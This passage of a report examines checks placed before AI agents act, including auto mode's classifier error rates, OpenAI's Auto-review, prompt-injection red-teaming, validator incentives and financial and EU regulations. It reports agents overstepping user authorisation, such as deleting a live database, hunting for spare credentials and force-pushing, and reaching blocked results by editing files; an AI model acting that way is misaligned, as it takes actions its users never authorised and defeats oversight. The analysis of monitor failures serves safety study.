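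Even a perfect enforcement point depends on the people who control it. In EBL-Core, local managers can't weaken the root policy, but Wu and colleagues leave open who may replace it. Anyone who can replace it can change what every later grant permits. The Open Agent Passport refuses calls when its service is unavailable, but an operator can choose to let them run during development or migration. The log records that choice but doesn't stop a payment from going through.

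Erik P lists "velocity pressure" among the obstacles to adopting such controls, because controls slow deployment and people skip them if nobody enforces them. A company should therefore expect requests to disable the check from honest managers with deadlines, and decide in advance who may agree to them. For supplier payments, it might divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who could hold it | Who should not hold it alone |
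|---|---|---|
| Replacing the root policy | The treasurer and a second officer, jointly | Purchasing |
| Creating a payment credential | The security team, with the treasurer's agreement | The team that runs the agent |
| Exempting a program from the check | The treasurer, after an independent test | The program's author |
| Appointing or dismissing a validator | The treasury | Purchasing |

United States securities rules follow a similar principle by requiring brokers to keep their pre-trade risk controls under their own direct and exclusive control.

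The company can also make it less tempting to switch the check off. If the enforcement point holds the only payment credential, turning it off stops all payments, so a manager in a hurry has a reason to get it repaired. Changes that loosen a rule could require a day's notice to the treasury, while changes that tighten one take effect immediately. Real emergencies can go through the override procedure, which leaves the check running for everything else.

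Another option is to divide the system among several organisations so that none of them can disable it alone. Erik P's design has four components: a registry of agents, a service that issues credentials, an enforcement point and a store of records. One provider can run all four, or several trusted operators can share them. If they are shared, an outage at any operator may stop the agent.

### Can the validator afford to refuse?

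Suppose an outside firm earns $60,000 a year for checking the company's payments. If each refusal raises the chance of losing the contract by five percentage points, a refusal costs the firm $3,000 on average. Approving a doubtful payment costs it nothing unless someone later discovers the mistake. Even an honest firm may start to approve payments it has doubts about.

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully after the regulator stopped letting plants choose and pay them. A company can copy part of that arrangement by paying the validator the same fee for a refusal as for an approval, and by giving it a fixed term that the purchasing team cannot end early. The treasury should decide whether to renew the contract, and should record its reasons. Replacing the validator should not lift earlier refusals.

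An employee may need more protection than an outside firm. The clerk in the payment example can't easily find another client, and works every day with the people whose payments the clerk refuses. Reporting to the treasury helps, and so does a manager who treats refusals as an ordinary part of the job. The company can also slip a few payments it knows are wrong into the clerk's work, with the bank details disabled. If the clerk spots the errors but approves the payments anyway to avoid an argument, the power to refuse isn't working in practice.

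### Holding the validator to account

Protecting validators from pressure can also protect those who are lazy, unreasonable or too cautious. A validator who is blamed for every bad approval but never for a wrongful refusal has a good reason to refuse almost everything.

The earlier threshold formula shows how large this effect can be. The company wants to stop a payment if the chance that it is wrong is above D / (D + L), or about 0.4%. A validator who thinks only about blame will refuse if that chance is above

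B_D / (B_D + B_L)

where B_D is the blame for stopping a good payment and B_L is the blame for approving a wrong one. If B_D is zero, the validator will refuse any payment that carries any risk at all. To bring the two thresholds into line, the company has to treat one bad approval as seriously as 240 wrongful refusals, because $480,000 is 240 times $2,000. That ratio is high, but it still gives the validator a reason to avoid needless refusals.

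The company also needs a record of what the validator did. In Erik P's design, the enforcement point signs a receipt for each refusal and each completed action. A refusal receipt includes a reason, and each receipt contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a missing receipt is easy to detect. Someone outside both the purchasing team and the validator's team could re-examine a random sample of refusals every few months.

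Wrongful refusals are easier to detect for payments than for many other actions. If the clerk wrongly refuses a payment, the supplier will complain and the company will learn of the mistake. If a validator refuses to let an agent delete some files, nobody may ever find out whether the deletion would have been harmless.

A validator who never answers stops the payment just as one who refuses does, but gives no reason that anyone can examine. The enforcement point should therefore also create a receipt when the deadline passes, and the company should count repeated silence against the validator.

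If the action could harm outsiders, someone who represents them should also examine the receipts, including those for actions the validator approved.

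## How accurate are the checks now placed before AI agents' actions?

Some coding agents now send risky commands to a second AI model, which decides whether they may run. The best-documented check of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview on 24 March, and auto mode is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions. Its measured miss rate for actions that go beyond what the user asked for ranges from 17% in Anthropic's own test to 81% in an independent one. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the tests counted as the user's permission.

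### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and those who tired of clicking could turn the prompts off altogether. Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes three tiers:

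1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

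The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage can therefore lift a mistaken block, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Otherwise the agent could cause a bad decision by writing "the user approved this earlier", or a hostile web page could influence the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

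This gives the classifier some independence from the agent's account of events, although both are usually Claude models. It also hides useful facts from the classifier. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. Claude Code now supplies the classifier with a few facts, such as whether a project contains unsaved changes that a command would discard.

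When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In unattended runs, where there is nobody to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run at this limit, but it now lets the agent keep working without the blocked action. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, an action does not run if the classifier returns no verdict, so auto mode fails closed.

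A user can lift many blocks by approving the action, but the approval must name the detail that makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a shared copy of the code, because it doesn't name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action.

Auto mode's default rules would cover the PocketOS incident, in which an agent in a different product found a token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database. One rule blocks searching for spare credentials, and another blocks deleting stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. How well these rules work depends on how often the classifier applies them correctly.

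### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the results after each stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

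An overreaching agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 (17%), so the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

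In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated partial consent as consent to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes. The user agreed to some tidying, but not to overwriting the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

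### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, the results would be:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 acceptable actions | About 400 | About 99,500 |

If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, only 83 of about 483 blocks are correct, or roughly one in six. Acceptable actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so there are more wrong blocks than right ones even though the false-block rate is low. If 1,000 of the actions were dangerous, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct. Anthropic's tests don't measure the real proportion of dangerous actions, because the company collected those actions separately.

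A coding agent that is wrongly blocked usually has to make one more attempt, so 400 wrong blocks may be acceptable if the check also stops 83 dangerous actions. But that many wrong blocks could cause alert fatigue.

The number of blocks is also a poor measure of how much harm a check prevents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions would produce a block in about 10% of sessions even if each session contained 26 acceptable actions and no dangerous ones.

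In the same example, the second stage removes about 8,100 false blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or nearly 780 fewer false blocks for each extra miss. That seems a good trade for ordinary coding.

If a payment classifier had the same error rates, adding the second stage would do more harm than good for the supplier payments. If 2% of payments are wrong, the second stage would prevent only about 38 false blocks for each extra wrong payment it let through, while missing a wrong $480,000 payment costs as much as 240 false blocks. The company would do better to use the cautious first stage alone and have an employee check whatever it flags.

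### How well people review commands

An ordinary user clicking through prompts may miss far more than 17 out of 100. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired by a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

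The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published overlap gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second validator who approves nearly everything stops almost no additional commands, however independent they are.

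People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The difference is so large that auto mode would probably outperform a distracted user outside the study too. But the testers were working in a test environment, where losing a file wouldn't harm them, and they knew they were being evaluated. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous and had replaced an unrelated prompt, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch than an overreaching action that fits the task. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each refused.

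#### Prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous actions would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence because every one should have been refused.

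Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of these users probably want a different approach and aren't worried about safety. Still, the contrast with individual commands suggests that people engage more when they face one decision they understand than when they face a long series of commands. This is another reason to check a complete plan before the agent starts.

Many users have also stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. OpenAI's researchers found that a sizable minority of the company's staff allowed every command starting with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything a program can do.

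#### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used either manual approval or auto mode. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each one. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

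The sessions came from real work, but users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if their reviewers are better. The flagged sessions may also differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison is consistent with the study of paid testers, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

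### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier in response. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

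A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent check.

This result provides little evidence about the accuracy of Anthropic's classifier, because the latest Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks on them succeeded. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which provide less evidence than 720 different attacks would. If each scenario counts once, no successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, responded that he would love to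 believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. When an action needs to leave the sandbox, Auto-review sends it to a separate AI agent instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after the other three.

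The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If the users were right, that suggests a false-block rate of at most about 0.9% on reviewed actions. But agreement with users is a poor measure of safety when users approve almost everything, because a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%.

Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a safety test, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and 0.7% of prompt injections in three categories, including the theft of secrets. When they added other categories, such as destructive deletions, misses rose to 9.8%, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the additional cases were not serious. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox.

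These figures don't show whether OpenAI's check is better than Anthropic's. The 9.7% comes from synthetic examples and the 17% from real ones, and each company chose its own examples.

### Tests with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have reported much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 software-maintenance tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. For example, a user might ask for old files to be removed without saying whose. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the permitted targets.

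Part of the problem was that auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without calling the classifier, and 36.8% of the actions were such edits. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The system therefore did not always invoke the check, as a reference monitor must. Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

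*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports November tests of newer versions of three products on the same tasks. The table gives the results during the original tasks.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
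| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checks blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The classifier's decisions on the same 24 Claude Code actions also varied, missing ten in one repeat test and 16 in another.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different tasks. It is also debatable whether all of these count as the classifier's mistakes. In the November test, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A validator can't know that Alex may delete only Alex's files if nobody has mentioned it.

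A validator can still detect that the request doesn't settle the question. Under Anthropic's stated principle, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user agrees, so the classifier should block an action whose target the user never specified. The high miss rates suggest that it often doesn't. But applying the principle strictly would also block much more acceptable work.

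#### Stating the limits

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose objects the agent could change and where. They gave the classifiers the same actions with and without this sentence.

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
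| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a developer only makes a classifier stricter or more lenient. Switching to a stronger model had not reduced both. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model declined to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks the action when that happens.

The sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more than the classifiers. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users will write rules that are incomplete or wrong.

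Software can also misapply a rule that a user has stated clearly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a prototype in which a model sorts tools into categories so that rules such as "never" can apply to them. The prototype failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

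Some errors remained because the classifier lacked relevant facts. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job owner's name is in an earlier search result that Claude Code's classifier does not receive. In a separate test across several models, classifiers with clear rules but no tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also received the results. Anthropic had found that tool results made its classifier worse, but it tested requests as users wrote them, often without clear limits. Tool results can also carry hostile text to the classifier. The software could instead look up the job's owner itself and give the classifier only that fact.

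Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk. The medium risk rating made up for the poor authorisation rating, which is the weakness that Lavi identifies in weighted scores.

### Judging effects instead of commands

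A command such as "clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the only copy of the source code in another, depending on a script that the classifier hasn't read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the program read and whether it tried to reach the network. A second model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

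The researchers compared Caper with auto mode on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 tasks that could lead to various harms, and YoloFS-Ext contains 102 in which a harmless-looking command runs a destructive tool.

| Check | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | False blocks on YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
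| Caper in its own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In this test, auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of the Claude model that Anthropic supplies, so its figures may differ from the product's. Caper used the same OpenAI model, so the comparison is still informative. Within Claude Code, the main change was that the model could examine what the command had done.

Having a model predict the effects was an inadequate substitute. It reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext to 3.9% but also blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks, because the model's predictions remained uncertain.

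Caper can't try out every high-impact action and then undo it. A company can test a database deletion on a copy, but it can't send $480,000 as a test and then restore the earlier state. A program may also behave differently the second time it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who knew about it, and they also recommend human review when the stakes are high.

### Are these checks good enough for high-impact actions?

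Suppose the company used a classifier to check its $480,000 payment, which starts with a 2% risk and should go ahead only if that risk falls below about 0.4%. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, an approved payment has a remaining risk of about 0.35%, which is just low enough. With a 30% miss rate, the top of the plausible range for Anthropic's 52 actions, the risk is about 0.6%. With Claude Code's error rates from the first November test, it is about 1.7%. The decision depends on which error rates apply, and all of them come from coding tasks.

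Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though the people in its study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that result if reviewers have a few important decisions to make and enough information to make them. The study tested people who faced a stream of prompts in somebody else's project, not an engineer who receives one request a week to delete a live database, along with its name, the date of its last backup and the reason for the deletion.

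Auto mode lets an operator combine fixed rules with the classifier. The operator can require a person's approval for certain commands, even if the classifier would allow them, and can block others in every mode. Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Like any fixed list, these rules can miss other ways of producing the same effect.

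## Where do laws and official standards already call for a check before execution?

A few binding rules require a check before an action takes effect. They cover narrow kinds of action, such as sending a share order to an exchange, and most were not written for AI agents. Official guidance on agents covers far more actions but is not binding.

### Share orders in the United States

The US market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, is probably the closest thing in law to a complete mandatory check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must have "reasonably designed" controls that:

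- reject an order that would push a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject an order whose price or size is outside the broker's limits, or that looks like a duplicate;
- stop any order that does not yet meet the legal requirements for entry;
- stop orders for securities that the customer may not trade;
- keep unauthorised people out of the trading system.

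The limits are hard blocks. The rule doesn't depend on who or what writes the order, so a broker must apply it to an AI agent's orders too. The standard of evidence is weaker, because the rule requires "appropriate" limits but lets the broker choose them, and a broker could set them so high that they never block an order.

The broker must also keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave a hedge fund to check the fund's own orders, however good the fund's software is. As an exception, the broker may hand some of the legal checks, but not the credit, price and size limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker that provides the access remains fully responsible.

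According to the National Law Review, SEC staff also let brokers use another firm's risk software if they keep exclusive control of it and don't rely solely on the vendor's assurance that it works. The same rule seems sensible for an operator that buys a validator for its agent.

Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker trading with its own money checks its own trades. The rule relies on a yearly review and a yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply. It does not require risk managers to be independent of the traders or senior to them, as a related SEC rule for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives does.

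#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, less than two years after the SEC adopted the rule, the broker Knight Capital sent mistaken orders to the market and eventually lost more than $460 million. SEC (2013) traces the error to 2005, when Knight moved some code in its order router (the program that sends orders to exchanges) and broke a function that it no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders set off the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

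That is almost 19,000 orders for each one a customer had placed. Knight traded about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 for each order it sent, so a limit on order size would probably have stopped very little. Two controls that the SEC found missing would have been more useful: comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and linking the account that received the shares to an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure.

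An operator can make the same comparison for an agent. If the finance team has approved 212 invoices, the enforcement point should not release a 213th payment, even if that payment looks normal.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so they are weaker evidence that warnings don't work than they first appear.

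The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule and required it to hire an independent consultant. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fine was about 2.6% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss was already a much stronger financial reason to install good controls than the fine, yet Knight hadn't installed them.

Knight's yearly review had not revealed the gap either. The firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This kind of review can find faults in existing checks, but it can't show that a check is missing. In the 2012 certificate, the chief executive did not even state that the controls complied with the rule. A regulator may learn that a firm lacks a legally required check only after the firm has lost the money.

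### Algorithmic trading in Britain and Europe

Britain's PRA similarly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls that keep their systems within "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and prevent erroneous orders. Another rule requires them to test and monitor those systems properly. The wording follows the EU directive MiFID II, which puts almost the same duty on firms in the EU.

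The British rule doesn't specify whether a limit has to be a hard block. The PRA still found that Citigroup's London broker had breached it, partly because the trader in the 2022 error could click through the soft warnings. It fined the firm £33.88 million. A firm that relies on dismissible warnings therefore can't assume it has met a duty to "prevent" bad orders.

The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately but never testing how an order moved through all of them. A check on an AI agent could easily have the same gap. The policy program and the bank connection might each pass their own tests, yet a payment that times out in one might go through unchecked in the other.

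### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a mandatory check written for AI from the start. It concerns remote biometric identification, or recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces.

Suppose a stadium uses cameras to look for people it has banned, in a country where that is legal, and the system reports a match. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official copy of the current text, bars the stadium from acting on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An AI agent that could lock the stadium's gates would presumably have to wait too, since it would be acting for the stadium.

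The paragraph is clear about the blocking power but less specific about the rest of the check. It specifies who must confirm a match, but not what they must look at or how sure they must be. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act (reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX), allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Under the recital, automatic logs can also serve as a record of the two verifications.

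Two colleagues who look at the same blurred photograph can easily make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and 60% of those errors come from the poor photograph. Both would then confirm about 6.2% of false matches, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

The conflict rule is also incomplete. If one of the two people checking a match refuses to confirm it, the stadium can't act on it, but the paragraph doesn't prohibit the stadium from asking a third colleague and counting the two who agree. Even if their errors were independent, this would raise the share of false matches that get through from 1% to 2.8%.

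#### The exception

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from the two-person requirement, but only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these uses could get someone arrested or turned away at a border, so the exemption may leave the people most at risk from a mistake with the least protection. The usual argument for the exemption is speed. A police officer looking for a violent suspect may not have a second trained person available, and delay can also cause harm, as with the patients in Strom's trial.

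#### When it takes effect

The two-person requirement is not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

Many systems will be exempt from the requirement for longer. If a system was on the EU market before that date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. According to a recital, this exemption covers a whole model, not just the units already sold. A private stadium could therefore install a new unit in 2029 without needing two people to confirm a biometric match, if the maker sold the first unit by November 2027 and hasn't significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't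 changed.

### The power to intervene is not a check

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 require developers to design every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. These paragraphs do not create a general requirement for approval before execution.

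All of this lets people intervene, but an action still runs unless somebody does so in time. A stop button would have been little use against PocketOS's nine-second deletion. Under the two-person rule, by contrast, nothing happens until the reviewers act.

A regulator could perhaps interpret the general duty of oversight as requiring approval before some actions. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and for an action that is both instant and irreversible, arguably only advance approval is effective. That reading seems reasonable to me, but the words do not plainly require it. The article leaves it to the developer to identify suitable measures and either build them in or pass them on to the organisation using the system. The Commission must publish guidelines on this part of the Act, which could settle the point.

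The duty also covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. The list includes uses such as recruitment, but not paying suppliers or cleaning up databases. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI products, but the code creates no duty to check what an agent does.

### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's framework comes much closer to describing a mandatory check for agents. The government launched it in January 2026, and Conventus Law, a legal news site, classes it as non-binding. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It uses "should" throughout, recommending human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments and permanent deletions, and refusal by default if the approver can't be reached.

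The framework gives better guidance than any of the binding rules on how a person should review an action. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk plain, without overwhelming the reviewer with logs. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. It can also track how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they answer, and look for reviewers whose decisions are unusual.

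IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are approving actions without properly checking them. Better evidence would come from planting dangerous actions, like those in Anthropic's study, and seeing whether reviewers reject them.

IMDA has less to offer on independence. One of its examples is Tencent's CodeBuddy, which explains complicated commands in plain language so that users understand what they are approving. This helps when the explanation is right, but if the agent misinterprets its own command, the user will approve a command that doesn't match the explanation. IMDA also recommends that contracts with outside suppliers set out each side's obligations, which is a start on liability, but it doesn't suggest who should pay for what. A large customer can make IMDA's advice binding by contractually requiring its suppliers to follow the framework. A supplier that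 ignores it can then be in breach of contract even though it has broken no law.

#### NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has so far worked mainly on identifying AI agents and defining what they may do. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and sessions in 2026 to hear from finance, health care and education. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation.

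Reliable identities would make an agent's authority much easier to check, but not the ownership of a supplier's bank account.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, also includes an older idea that fits agents well. Under dual authorisation, two authorised people must approve a command before it runs, and each organisation chooses which commands this covers. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that NIST plans a series of "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST could use an overlay to recommend dual authorisation for deleting live data, a small step that would be useful to companies like PocketOS.

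#### Cyber-security agencies

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices may also suit organisations that only use such agents. None of the ten headings is about approving individual actions. The practices concentrate on containing an agent and stopping it quickly when something goes wrong. For example, network access should go through a monitored gateway, and after an incident somebody should verify the containment before the agent restarts.

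However, NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their security. This is a strong argument for hard blocks and another reason to keep payment credentials inside the enforcement point.

Their definition of an incident includes unauthorised financial transactions only if nobody instructed the agent to make them, and hidden instructions from an attacker count as instructions. A payment that an agent made because it followed instructions in a forged invoice would be an ordinary security incident instead.

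The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance and its notice after the gym-booking case are also advice.

### How the texts compare

The table scores six of these texts on the five parts of a mandatory check.

| Text | Force | Evidence | Independence | Conflict rule | Blocking power | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Binding | Partly: limits that the broker sets | Partly: the broker checks its customers, but also itself | Partly: breaking any one limit means rejection | Yes | Partly: fines, no compensation |
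| UK algorithmic-trading rule | Binding | Partly: "appropriate" limits | No | No | Yes | Partly: fines, no compensation |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Binding from December 2027 | No standard for what the two people examine | Partly: they may be colleagues | Partly: two must agree, but a third may replace one who refuses | Yes | Partly: fines, no compensation |
| AI Act, general oversight | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No | No | Partly: people can stop the system | Partly: fines, no compensation |
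| Singapore's framework | Advice | Partly: a clear request and a competent reviewer | No | Partly: no answer means refusal | Yes | Partly: contracts should divide duties |
| NIST's dual authorisation | Optional | No | Partly: two people | Partly: both must approve | Yes | No |

These texts cover blocking power best. Five of the six would stop an action that lacks the required approval. None sets a full standard of evidence or specifies who compensates a person harmed by an action that the check wrongly allowed. Compensation is left to other bodies of law, such as payment law and product liability.

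The binding rules that require a check are also the narrowest. I suspect this is more because the actions they cover are easy to check than because they are dangerous. A share order has a price and a size that a computer can compare with a limit, and it has to go through a broker to reach the exchange, so the regulator knows whom to hold responsible. Two people can check a face match by answering a single question. An agent's command to a cloud service may have no price or size, and the agent may have several other ways to produce the same effect.

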